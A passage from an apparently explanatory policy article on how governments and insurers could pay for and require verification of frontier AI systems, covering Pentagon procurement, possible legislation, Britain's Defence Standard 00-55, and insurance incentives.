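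The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could also weaken the evidence that suppliers give the Pentagon. A supplier that has seen a competitor lose business over a disagreement may hesitate to report that a requirement is unsafe or that its own proof has a gap. Military leaders are also in a hurry. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, promised in November to "aggressively pursue super intelligence," and verification would compete with that goal for time and staff. Civilian agencies have less money, but they could write some of the requirements instead and are more likely to include protections for the people their systems affect.

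Legislation could reach developers that don't sell to the government. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without an existing or new statute. A statute could also give companies a right to appeal, which the June order doesn't. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write such a law, with mandatory disclosure and court review. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Lau and colleagues say it is unclear what form any AI legislation would take, and the president could veto it.

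Legislators would also face the same problem as Britain's Defence Standard 00-55, which required proofs before many suppliers could produce them. In contracts, the government can try a requirement on a few willing bidders and drop it if nobody can comply. But if a danger already affects the whole public, waiting for results from a series of small purchases could take too long.

Insurance would avoid some of the politics. Suppose a proof reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 2 percent to 1 percent. The insurer would expect to save $500,000 a year and could lower the premium by about that much, which might be enough to pay for the proof. But insurers cover losses only up to the policy's limit. If the same failure would do $5 billion of damage to other people, preventing it is worth a hundred times as much to society as to the insurer. The supplier would pay for as much verification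 as that damage justifies only if it were legally liable for the damage above the limit and had enough money to cover it.

Insurers also need a record of past failures to estimate those percentages, and frontier AI has a very short one. Federal contracts could help build that record if agencies published what each proof cost, how often a monitor blocked a request, and which failures it missed.
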